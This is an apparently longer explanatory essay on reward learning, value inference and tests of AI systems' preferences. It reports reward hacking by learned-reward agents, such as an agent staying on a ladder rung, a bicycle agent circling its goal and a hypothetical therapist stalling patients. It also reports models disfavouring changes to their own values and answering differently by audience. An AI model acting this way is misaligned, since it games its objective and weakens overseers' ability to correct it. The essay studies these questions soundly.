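Marklund and colleagues give the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats them only for her health. Marklund and colleagues show that confusing means with ends does almost as much harm as possible in some environments, even though one might expect a system that rewards the means to at least do what a person does on the way to the end.

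They call the error conflation. Let r be the true reward of each state, V* its state value when the agent acts in the best way, and r̂ the reward that the system has learned. Then r̂ conflates reward and value if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the system has taken state value for reward altogether. The constants c and k are there because rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount everywhere, doesn't change which behaviour scores best. (The process in their example never ends, so they subtract the long-run average reward from each step when they calculate V*. Otherwise the total could be infinite.)

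Their example has three abstract states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. They fit the impatient solver, who endures being stuck to get the answer. In the common state, she has no problem worth working on, and the reward is 0. At the instrumental goal, she is stuck on a good problem, and the reward is −1. At the terminal goal, she understands it, and the reward is M. In the first two states, she chooses at each step whether to stay or try to move on. If she tries to leave the common state, she succeeds only with a small probability ε. If she tries to move on from being stuck, she always reaches understanding, and from there she always returns to the common state.

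Take M = 20 and ε = 0.01, and let each step be a day. If the system always moves on, she waits an average of 100 days for a good problem, is stuck for one day and enjoys understanding it for one day. She gets 19 units of reward in 102 days, or about 0.19 per day, which is the highest possible average. Now suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except that it gives +1 for being stuck instead of −1.

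| What the system does | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 19/102, about 0.19 | 21/102, about 0.21 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps her stuck | −1 | 1.00 |

The system keeps her stuck forever and never gives her the answer it has ready, because keeping her stuck scores 1.00 against 0.21. As a result, she gets the worst possible average.

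The error doesn't have to be as large as this. The system prefers to keep her stuck whenever the learned reward for being stuck is more than

(0 + 0.01 × 20) / 1.01 ≈ 0.198

so a figure of 0.1 is harmless and a figure of 0.2 is disastrous. We can also put the threshold in terms of β. Relative to the common state, being stuck has a state value of 18.6 and understanding has one of 19.8. Being stuck is worth almost as much because understanding is only a day away. Mixing a little over 6% of these values into the true reward is enough to take the system past the threshold, and the +1 in the table corresponds to about 10%.

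Their first theorem generalizes this. For any degree of conflation, however small, the policy that does best by the learned reward has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. A bigger prize makes matters worse because it also makes being stuck more valuable, so conflation adds a bigger false reward to being stuck. The system can collect that false reward every day, but it collects the prize only about once in 100 days. For small numbers like these, the system goes wrong roughly when β is greater than ε + 1/M.

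### Where the false reward comes from

In a common method of reward learning, people see pairs of short clips of behaviour and choose the one they prefer. The method assumes that their choices depend only on the rewards inside the clips:

P(first clip) = σ(total reward in first − total reward in second)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a large positive difference gives nearly 100%. The system then looks for the rewards that best fit the choices.

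People also think about what will happen after a clip ends. Suppose the impatient solver compares two clips that start on a day when she has no problem to work on. In the first she finds a good problem and is stuck on it, and in the second she finds nothing. The rewards inside the first clip total 1 less than those inside the second, but she prefers the first because she expects to understand the problem the next day. The formula has no term for the next day, so the best fit accounts for her whole preference by assigning being stuck a reward about 18.6 higher than that of the common state.

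This is the second theorem of Marklund and colleagues. They assume unlimited data, people who judge a clip by its rewards plus the state value at its end, and comparisons between single steps from the same starting state. If those comparisons link all the states together, the learned reward is the state value plus a constant, so β = 1. Their third theorem applies this to the three-state example. The system keeps her stuck for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that M is greater than

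(1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

With ε = 0.01, this is about 1.01. Understanding a problem is worth a day of being stuck only if M is above 1, so the method fails in nearly every case where the goal is worth pursuing. With longer clips, the system learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone, but by the first theorem a mixture can be enough.

The example depends on the end being hard to return to, and on the means being easy to stay at but giving much less reward than the average. If half of her attempts to find a good problem succeeded (ε = 0.5), the same mistaken +1 would do no harm, because moving on would score 5.25 by the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem applies only to this example, and that a reward learned in a real setting is unlikely to be an exact mixture of the kind they define.

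They do cite two real cases, both from a 2018 study in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This game has both features, since an agent can reach the top rung repeatedly but can finish the level only once. In *Private Eye*, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. This earned it learned reward but no points in the game. Two video games are limited evidence about other settings.

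Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that has learned from transcripts that it is good when a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder resists washing their hands for a minute. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist earns the most learned reward by repeating the one-minute exercise and never moving on to longer ones. Any competent company would notice and correct this, but they reply that the therapist might then settle on some other intermediate step, which the company would also have to correct.

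### Paying for progress

Programmers have long rewarded progress on purpose, because an agent that gets no reward until the end can take a long time to learn. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong in the same way. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle and got a reward for moving closer to its destination. It learned to ride in circles around the destination without ever arriving.

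The following year, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to reward progress without changing which policies are best. The programmer gives each state a number called its potential, Φ, and adds a bonus to the reward for each step:

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With no discount (γ = 1), the bonuses an agent gains and loses by going round in a circle add up to zero. The bicycle agent received a bonus for approaching the goal but no penalty for riding away.

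In the solver's case, we can use the state values (0, 18.6 and 19.8) as potentials. She then gets a bonus of 18.6 for finding a good problem, but only on the day she finds it. With the bonuses included, every step of the right policy has an average reward of about 0.19, while another day of being stuck brings no bonus and has a reward of −1, so the system moves on.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, use this result to explain why standard reward learning often works well. They think people judge a clip by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best available. If so, the system learns the "advantage" of each action, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for the others. Using exact advantages as rewards amounts to using state values as potentials, which leaves the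 best policies unchanged. An agent also learns faster from these advantages than from the true reward.

This is consistent with Marklund and colleagues. For the impatient solver, being stuck is nearly as good a position as understanding, but staying stuck is a bad action. A system will keep her stuck if it learns how good each position is, but not if it learns how good each action is compared with the alternatives.

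Learned advantages are only approximate, however. If the two clips in each pair are equally long, adding 0.1 to the reward for every step changes none of the comparisons, so the overall level of reward can't be determined from the data. In a task that can end, that level affects whether the agent finishes. If the rewards around any loop add up to more than zero, the agent can repeat that loop forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will finish even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds, comparing agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and this reasoning correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

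A puzzle ends, so an assistant with this fault might prolong it or rush the solver through it, depending on an arbitrary constant. Knox and colleagues partly fixed the problem by adding to the clips some steps from after the end of the task, where the reward is always zero.

### People who choose badly

So far, the person has known how to get what she wants. Real people procrastinate, forget things and misjudge their chances, so a system has to work out both what someone wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle this. They treat a person as a pair consisting of a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. All of these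 pairs fit the woman with the dominoes:

- She wants the answer and is fairly good at looking for it.
- She wants never to learn the answer and is hopeless at avoiding it.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing.
- She wants nothing, and her behaviour is a fixed routine.

If people always chose perfectly, watching them in enough different situations would reveal their rewards, up to rescaling. But when people choose imperfectly, even knowing what they would do in every possible situation isn't enough to determine their rewards.

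Choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, doesn't single out the first pair, which is the sensible one. The third and fourth pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be, because they add almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. The second is about as simple as the first, because it just reverses the first pair's goal and planner. The first is probably more complicated than the third and fourth, because it has to specify which mistakes she makes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim only informally, but their arguments are plausible. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would include many such details.

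Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject the second explanation using assumptions about what counts as reasonable, which we didn't learn from observation alone. The same assumptions affect the dispute over status. Suppose a mathematician loses interest in a theorem when she learns that she would have to publish it anonymously. Two people who agree about everything she has ever done could still disagree about whether this was a mistake. Someone who thinks she wants respect will say she made a sensible choice. Someone who thinks she loves the problem may call it a lapse, as when a person who wants to be fit skips a run.

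Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. On this assumption, a solver who tries six hopeless arrangements of dominoes before noticing the colours is saving herself the effort of a more systematic search. The assumption would make it much harder to explain why someone with limited time kept working towards an answer she wanted to avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea that explains biases as adaptations to our ancestors' environment. They objected that it would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people want roughly what evolution "wants". The second objection doesn't apply to a system that assumes only that thinking takes time and effort, without assuming what people's goals are. That is still an assumption about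 people, though a reasonable one.

### Modelling what people expect

A more direct way to avoid conflation is to add the missing term to the formula. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) score each clip by the rewards inside it plus V, the person's own estimate of the rewards that will follow from the clip's last state. The system then learns r and V together. In chess, for instance, a player who cares only about winning will often prefer clips in which her side captures the opponent's queen. The system should learn that the capture leads to a state with a high V but has no reward of its own.

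The person's expectations don't have to be correct. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One knew the walls were solid. The other thought a robot leaving one side would reappear on the opposite side, and so believed that every corner was close to the goal. They made different choices, but the system recovered the same reward from both. Similarly, a solver who did puzzles only because she thought they impressed her friends would show a high V for solving them and no reward. If she was wrong about her friends, a good assistant would tell her, though it would have no reason to mention this to someone who liked puzzles for their own sake.

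The system needed about 15,000 comparisons to get its average error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At ten seconds each, a person would take about 42 hours to make them, even though the task was only to find one corner of a small grid. It learned even more slowly when the expected future rewards were larger.

The simulated people also chose exactly as the system assumed. Marklund and Van Roy find that their method still recovers the right reward if people look only at what happens inside the clips. But if people judge by regret and have false beliefs about the world, neither this method nor the others they considered is reliable. They also assume that reward depends only on a state the system can observe. They call this a strong assumption, and it is hard to tell by watching someone stuck on a problem for an hour whether she is enjoying herself.

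### Better comparisons, offers and questions

Comparing clips that end in the same state can greatly reduce the data the system needs. The person expects the same future after each clip, so V cancels out and only the rewards inside the clips matter. In simulations, Marklund and Van Roy found that the system learned faster from such pairs.

We could use this to tell the impatient solver from the contented one. Each compares two evenings that end at ten o'clock with the same answer. In the first, she is stuck for three hours. In the second, she is stuck for one hour and spends the other two on something she neither likes nor dislikes. The impatient solver loses 1 for each hour she is stuck, so she scores the evenings at −3 and −1 and prefers the second. The contented solver gains 1 for each hour she is stuck, so she scores them at 3 and 1 and prefers the first.

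This works only if the evenings end in the same state. Someone might value an answer more, or understand it better, because it took her three hours, and then the two endings would differ in a way the clips don't show.

An assistant can also learn a person's goals by making offers, as in the removal test. It can offer to tell her the answer without knowing in advance which kind of solver she is. The table uses the earlier figures for what an evening is worth to each kind of solver, and assumes the assistant thinks the two kinds are equally likely.

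| What the assistant does | Impatient solver | Contented solver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Tells her the answer | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Offers and lets her decide | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |

Offering the answer is better by 1.5, provided that the interruption does her less harm than that and she decides well. She may decide badly, since people who want to solve something themselves can give in after two bad hours and regret it. Offering the answer is also a poor way to identify someone who wants status, because she might refuse out of shame.

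Asking her what she wants is even easier, and it is often enough. If she says she would like a hint, the assistant can give her one without knowing whether she wants it out of curiosity or pride. Asking is less reliable for learning what she values in general. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that how people assess their own values changes with something as trivial as the order of the questions. An assistant that asked first about her proudest moments might hear more about achievement than one that asked first about her favourite evenings.

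The questions and offers may also change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people's preferences exist at several levels and over different periods, and that people partly construct them through their interactions. An assistant that offers the answer every evening might gradually turn her from a contented solver into an impatient one. Its records would show that she accepts most of its offers, so it would seem to be serving her preferences well. To detect this, someone would have to compare her with similar people who had no assistant, or ask whether she is glad of the change.

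### Wanting one's work to matter

Most of these methods assume that a person cares only about which states she passes through. But some of the mathematicians who were unhappy about AI proofs seem to care about what would have happened without their own contribution. *What if people value their work mattering?*, which an economist posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, tries to include this in an economic model. Economists can easily include enjoyment of an activity in a person's utility, but they have no standard way to represent enjoyment that fades when she knows AI has usually done the work first.

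The post's solution is to put the marginal product of her labour, meaning how much more gets produced when she works a little more, directly into her utility, alongside her consumption. A mathematician adds to the stock of mathematics if she is the first to settle a major question, but not if she privately rediscovers what AI has already published, however much she enjoys it.

In this model, AI could make people worse off even if it makes them rich. Whether it does depends on whether wealth can replace the feeling of being useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that consumption and mattering both start at 1, and that AI then raises consumption to 100 and reduces mattering to 0.1. If each is a good substitute for the other, so that utility is their ordinary average, it rises from 1 to about 50. If they are complements, meaning that each is worth little without the other, we might use the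 harmonic mean instead:

2 / (1/100 + 1/0.1) ≈ 0.2

Utility falls from 1 to 0.2, and extra consumption can't raise it above that. Subsidizing mathematicians' wages wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would raise their pay without making their work more productive.

The economist calls marginal product an imperfect proxy, accepts that people can matter outside their work, and claims only to have shown that such a loss is possible. The model doesn't establish whether anyone has these preferences. One commenter proposed a good test, which is to ask whether you would want to ban AI that was already solving all the problems in your field so that people needed you again. Someone who had defended the mathematicians conceded that such a ban would be hard to justify, but said that in this scenario nobody would have spent decades preparing for the work. Part of the complaint therefore seems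 to be about a lost investment or broken expectations. Another possibility is that people want to be useful for its own sake, but only where there is a real need, just as a doctor may love being needed without wanting anyone to fall ill.

An assistant would have trouble detecting this goal from a person's choices. If a mathematician finds a proof without knowing that an AI system found it the day before, she behaves exactly as she would if she were the first to find it, but she doesn't get what she wanted. An assistant that knew her goal would choose tasks that make her own work count for more, such as searching the literature or checking her calculations, and it might refrain from solving the problem itself.

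### Goals that are not states

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that reward functions are a poor way to represent what people want. A reward function usually scores each moment and adds up the scores. It can't easily represent a wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier. Wanting to solve a problem oneself is similar. The moment when the solver knows the answer may look the same whether she worked it out or peeked, so it would get the same score either way unless the description of the state includes how she got there.

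We could instead assign a utility to each whole history. This covers promises and unaided solutions, but it makes inference even harder. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may prefer apples, or she may assign a utility of 1 to buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges, and 0 to every other history. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer representations with more structure, such as logical formulas about the order of events, or small programs that keep track of past events. Davidson and colleagues used programs of this kind to keep score in games that people had invented, and a similar program for the dominoes could withhold the point from someone who had looked up the answer.

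They also object to the word "reward" because researchers use it to mean what is desirable in itself, a biological signal that helps an animal learn, and a bonus that marks progress towards something else. Using one word for all three can easily lead someone to mistake a means for an end before any system has learned anything.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people may have no overall ranking of what they want. Suppose a mathematician can't decide between spending a year understanding an AI proof and spending it looking for a small theorem of her own. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra $100 for one of them should settle it. If it doesn't, she may have no fixed rate at which she would trade understanding for discovery, and a system built to infer that rate would produce one anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe such decisions in three stages. She evaluates the options by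 separate standards, such as beauty or originality, then weighs those standards against one another as far as she can, and then makes a choice, which is the only stage that a record of her choices shows.

They conclude that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to agree on, instead of trying to maximize one person's preferences. Learned rewards can still be adequate for narrow tasks such as helping with mathematics homework, where it is usually clear how to balance correctness against length.

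This would solve some of the difficulties with the dominoes. A good tutor asks before giving away an answer, whether or not she knows why her pupil wants to solve the problem. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help. If the solver asks her assistant to find her something to do for the next year, the assistant can't rely on good manners alone to choose between a textbook, an unsolved problem and a puzzle club.

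## What tests on AI systems show about their goals

Researchers have to infer an AI system's goals from its choices, just as an assistant has to infer a person's goals from hers. The researchers know less to start with, because the system may not resemble a person and could have goals that no person has.

### Digits of pi

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. For example, he says we can easily conceive of an AI whose only final goal is to calculate decimal places of pi forever. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, so an intelligent agent could have a goal that we find pointless.

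Someone might object that we know people calculate digits of pi because they find it interesting or want the record and the admiration that comes with it. If nobody wants the digits for their own sake, perhaps no mind could want them that way.

The premise is doubtful. People have risked electric shocks to learn how a magic trick works, and someone curious about the next digit of pi wants to know that digit. Even if the objector were right about every person who ever lived, that wouldn't show that a different kind of mind is impossible, just as the lack of wheeled animals doesn't show that nobody can build a cart. Bostrom points out that human minds form a small, tight cluster among all possible minds, since we share a brain design and an evolutionary history. He expects even an alien to be more like us than an AI need be, because the alien would have evolved too and might well care about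 food, injury or its reputation.

Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower thesis in *General purpose intelligence* (2012), which excludes goals too complicated for the agent to use and goals about the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot. He argues that anyone who denies this narrower thesis must believe that for some goal no efficient agent could ever exist, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to build one, which is very implausible for a goal like calculating pi.

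Armstrong also answers the claim that people work on abstract problems only as a means to something else. Someone with a gun to her head will solve equations or push buttons in whatever order the gunman demands. Her terminal goal is to survive, but she puts all her intelligence into the equations. Armstrong suggests combining both roles in one AI, where a simple routine checks the answers and punishes the rest of the system when they are wrong. If people can pursue something only as a means, a machine built this way could pursue it as an end.

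Whether the system would really want digits depends on what we count as the agent, as in Wei Dai's model of the master and the slave. The calculating part wants only to avoid punishment, but the system as a whole behaves as if it wanted digits. Armstrong adds that if the calculating part were anything like a human, it would soon adopt the digits as a goal, and the gunman would become unnecessary. Mill described much the same process in people who come to love money.

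Commenters on the essay raised better objections. One pointed out that AIXI, the mathematically ideal agent in Armstrong's argument, can maximize only a reward signal that it receives. An AIXI rewarded for calculating digits would stop calculating if it found an easier way to get the signal. Armstrong accepted the correction. It shows that AIXI is a poor example, but not that every design would have the same fault.

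Another commenter suggested that an agent might need philosophical ability to become very intelligent, and that the same ability might lead it to drop arbitrary goals. People sometimes give up a pursuit, such as collecting stamps, when it comes to seem arbitrary, but they usually judge it by other things they care about. A machine whose only goal was to produce digits would have no other goal to judge that one by, and dropping it would mean producing fewer digits. The commenter thought we know too little about philosophical ability to call convergence very unlikely, which seems fair.

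### Goals that come from training

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Bostrom says in a note that it doesn't imply we could easily give a superintelligent agent any goal we chose. He did think it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. That may be true if programmers write the goal themselves, but developers now produce AI systems mainly by training them, without writing their goals directly.

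Human motives are more informative here, because they also came from a process that rewarded results, and people ended up wanting many different things. Evolved rewards in simulations and the shards that Pope and Turner describe work in a similar way. If these are any guide, a system trained to calculate pi might end up with several partly independent values, such as getting answers right, finishing what it starts and pleasing whoever checks its answers. Some of these could have begun as means of earning reward. This is only an analogy, since neural networks don't grow up or need food as people do, but it makes a single goal seem less likely than the thesis alone might suggest.

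Armstrong similarly wrote that the thesis would matter less as people learned how AI would actually work, because some goals would then be much more likely than others.

Heylighen goes further and argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models at all. In his view, they absorb human values as well as knowledge from the text they learn from, and those values help them focus on what is relevant. He thinks an intelligence without such values would have too many possibilities to search through. He also argues that language models have no goals of their own because, unlike living things, they don't have to keep themselves going. They produce outputs for people and take their goals from people's prompts. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, likewise treats an AI system's ends as imposed from outside by design, training and use, just as people give a bed the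 function of being slept on.

The first of these arguments is a good reason not to expect a language model to care only about pi. The claim about imposed ends is weaker than it seems, because a goal's origin doesn't determine its aim. Humans evolved a taste for sugar because it helped them get energy, but people often eat sweets just for the taste. Training could similarly give a system a goal that it pursues for its own sake, and we have to test the system to find out whether it has one.

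### Agents that want surprises

Some agents have an interest in new things because their programmers rewarded it. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including many Atari games, without showing them the score. An agent predicted what it would see after each action, and its reward was larger the worse its prediction turned out to be:

reward = (what it predicted − what it saw)²

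The agents made good progress in many of the games. They even learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict. Survival was purely an instrumental goal that served their terminal goal of reaching situations they could not predict.

The researchers then put an agent in a maze with a television whose channels changed at random when the agent pressed a button. The television made the agent much slower to learn its way to the goal. Suppose the prediction error in a new corridor is 1 on the first visit and halves on each later one, and the television's is always 0.9. On the second visit the corridor's error is only 0.5, so the agent gets more reward by continuing to change channels.

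The television is in effect a removal test, because it takes away anything to learn and leaves only the surprise. The agent keeps watching, which shows that it was seeking surprise. Someone who had seen it explore mazes and games might have mistaken this for a desire to understand its surroundings. A person would tire of a screen of random pictures fairly quickly, which suggests that human curiosity isn't simply a taste for surprise.

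This agent resembles Bostrom's example. The digits of pi look random to anything that can't calculate them, so an agent that had to guess each one would keep being surprised and might read them forever. But the digits would be only a means, because any other unpredictable sequence would work as well.

Burda and some of the same colleagues soon tried rewarding an agent for its error in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly chosen neural network that received the same scene as input. That output involves no chance, so the error shrinks as scenes become familiar. Another remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions. The agent then receives 0.5 and 0.25 on successive visits to the corridor, and nothing for watching the television.

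A commenter on Armstrong's essay described how rewarding improvement can also go wrong. According to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of beauty, roughly, we are most pleased when we work hard to find a short description of something that seemed to have none. The commenter proposed encrypting a few terabytes of data with a weak key. Anyone who found the key by searching through the possibilities could then describe all the data in a few kilobytes. Under the theory, this should delight them, and it should never get dull, however many times the commenter repeated it with a new key. But a person would surely be as bored by the tenth key as Yudkowsky thinks we should be by Peer's table legs, because they would learn nothing from it about how to find the eleventh.

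### Asking language models what they prefer

Nobody explicitly gave language models a final goal, such as a reward for curiosity, so researchers have tried to find the models' goals by asking them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models repeatedly choose between two outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to global poverty falling by 10%, and some described work, such as spending an hour on an essay about Hume's *Treatise*.

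The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, because a model with no preference often just picks whichever option comes first, or always the second. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and chose these numbers to match the models' answers as well as possible:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ turns the gap into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

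More capable models gave answers that fitted such numbers better. The largest models contradicted themselves (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in fewer than 1% of the triples the researchers sampled. GPT-4o's preferences also changed little when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or put them inside logs of programming work, so at least for that model, the answers weren't just noise.

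But a utility of this kind corresponds to state value, not reward. A model that prefers $500,000 to $10 presumably doesn't value money for its own sake. Anyone who read the list of utilities as a list of terminal goals would be mistaking some instrumental goals for terminal ones.

Mazeika and colleagues designed a separate test for instrumental values. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. For example, someone might work hard or not, and then get a promotion or not. If a model values the starting states only as means to the endings, its utility for each starting state should equal the average utility of the endings, weighted by how likely each ending is from that state. The researchers looked for rewards on the endings that came closest to producing all four utilities, and called the remaining mismatch the instrumentality loss.

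The table shows how this works with invented utilities. In the realistic version, hard work leads to promotion 70% of the time and coasting 20%. The other version swaps these odds. Both fits use least squares.

| State | Model's utility | Closest fit, realistic odds | Closest fit, swapped odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted | 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Not promoted | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Works hard | 7 | 7 | 3.1 |
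| Coasts | 2 | 2 | 6.1 |

One pair of rewards fits perfectly, with zero loss, when the odds are realistic, but no pair fits closely when the odds are swapped. If the model also valued hard work for its own sake and rated it at 10, no pair would fit well even with realistic odds, so the test can detect some terminal values.

The loss was lower in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The loss was much higher when they used unrealistic odds. They conclude that the models value some outcomes as means to an end.

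That reading is reasonable, but there are other possible explanations. Small models answer less consistently about everything, so their utilities would fit any theory badly, and part of the trend may just be that larger models' answers are less noisy. A model could also have learned from its training text that people speak well of hard work, and so have arrived at 7 without considering the odds of promotion. The unrealistic odds could distinguish these explanations, but only if the models knew about them. A model that valued hard work purely as a means should value it less after learning that it made promotion less likely. If only the researchers' calculation used the new odds, the higher loss shows that the models' preferences fit realistic odds better than unrealistic ones, which is less surprising.

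We also can't learn much about puzzles from scenarios about promotion, but a scenario about puzzles would be easy to write. Suppose a model can either work on the domino puzzle, with a 70% chance of finding the answer, or look the answer up and be sure of it. If knowing the answer is worth 10 and not knowing it is worth 0, a model that wanted only to know would rate looking it up at 10 and working on it at 7. A model that rated working on it at 11 would be adding at least 4 for the work itself, or for having found the answer unaided.

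Even a clear result would only show what the model says it prefers, since the model gives nothing up by choosing one description over another. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that the models answer different kinds of question consistently, but the choices were still hypothetical.

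### Wanting to keep one's values

The same researchers asked whether models would accept a change in their own values. For pairs of outcomes where a model preferred one, they described a future in which that preference had reversed. They treated a reversal as more serious when the original preference was stronger. More capable models tended to rate futures with serious reversals lower, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't indicate that current models actively resist changes.

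An agent might dislike such a change for two different reasons. Bostrom argues that almost any agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still pursues them. But an agent could also have a final goal about its own character, such as being compassionate, and would then care about its values regardless of what they led to. Bostrom suspects that people let their values drift partly because they don't know precisely what those values are.

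A person might object to a change for either reason. Suppose someone offers the woman with the dominoes a pill that would make her love carving table legs and forget about puzzles. If she refuses because a conjecture she cares about would go unproved, she should accept the pill once she learns that a colleague is about to prove it. If she still refuses, she wants to go on being someone who cares about puzzles, or she expects to enjoy puzzles more than carving.

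Mazeika and colleagues' questions don't distinguish between a model that objects to losing a preference because of the consequences and one that values having the preference, because a model that becomes indifferent to an outcome may also do less to bring it about. An experimenter could describe a future in which the model's preference reverses but it never again makes a decision that affects the outcome. A model that objected only because of the consequences should then be indifferent to the change. One that still objected might value having the preference, or might have learned from human writing that losing one's values is sad for anyone.

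The preferences are easy to change. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 10,000 answers from a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. This doesn't show which of the preferences were terminal, because a terminal goal can also be easy to change, as Peer's desire to make table legs was.

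### A taste for difficult tasks

Some current models express a preference for hard problems. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describing how it tested the model. *Task Preferences*, an online summary of the relevant part of the card, says that Anthropic had models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 invented tasks. For every model, the best predictors of its choices were how helpful, how harmless and how difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's choices correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any model tested before it, and it was the first to show a clear preference for tasks that called for independent exploration.

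In June, Anthropic reported that the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, had the strongest preference yet for difficult, creative and beneficial tasks. Its favourites included inventing fictional worlds and reasoning about introspection, whereas another recent model, Opus 4.8, mostly preferred technical work. Anthropic writes that it is unsure how these preferences arise, though an attraction to challenges seems appealing "at a naive first glance", perhaps because we would think it healthy in a person.

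A model that chose difficult problems because it liked them would resemble the contented solver. But developers train models partly on people's approval, so a model might choose difficult problems because it expects people to approve. Developers try to reward helpfulness and harmlessness, so we would expect those two results from a model that wants approval. The choice of difficult problems is a little more surprising, because a model that wanted approval for its results should prefer easy tasks, where it is more likely to succeed, though it might still expect credit for being ambitious.

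Other findings suggest that the audience affects what models say. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5 about its situation, interviewers who led it in a positive direction got ratings 0.85 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those who led it in a negative one. Models' internal representations of emotions also became more positive when a question was introduced as coming from the company's model welfare team. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a critical review of an earlier model, says that model answered such questions as if it had been trained on how to answer them. These results concern models' feelings about their circumstances, and who is asking may have less effect on which tasks models choose.

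The models themselves express the same doubt. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview 25 times whether it endorsed the document that sets out the values the company trains it to have. Each time, it said yes and pointed out that the question was circular. In another exchange it wrote, "If any spec-trained model would endorse any spec, my endorsement is worthless". The argument is good, but it isn't evidence of unusual self-knowledge. Anthropic found that recent models express this sort of doubt much more often than older ones, and suspects they picked it up from discussions in their training data.

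Anthropic also looks inside its models for patterns of activity that correspond to emotions. In the interviews, the sentences that scored highest for joy were mostly ones in which Mythos 5 expressed pleasure at the question, for instance by calling it genuinely interesting. Anthropic warns that these measurements also respond to the surface meaning of the words, so a cheerful sentence might score highly even if the model had no real interest in the question.

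None of these tests distinguishes liking a task from expecting approval for it. Tests based on the removal test might. The table assumes that the model believes what it is told and has only one motive.

| Why it chooses hard tasks | Told that the graders prefer easy ones | Told that somebody has already solved the problem | Left with time and no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It likes working on them | Still chooses hard ones | Carries on | Finds a hard problem |
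| It wants useful problems solved | Chooses whichever is more useful | Moves to an unsolved one | Finds a useful problem |
| It expects approval | Switches to easy ones | Carries on if the effort still impresses | Does what it thinks people would like to see |

The last column is a version of the psychologists' free choice measure, and it has the same weakness as a promise of anonymity. A model can't be sure that nobody will read its work, and usually somebody will. The first column looks more useful, because it sets approval against difficulty directly. It would also help if the model had to give something up for its choice. Anthropic already does this in another test, by asking models whether they would accept being less helpful in exchange for improvements to their own circumstances. Mythos 5 was more willing than other recent models to put the user first. An experimenter could similarly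 ask how much helpfulness a model would give up for a more interesting problem.

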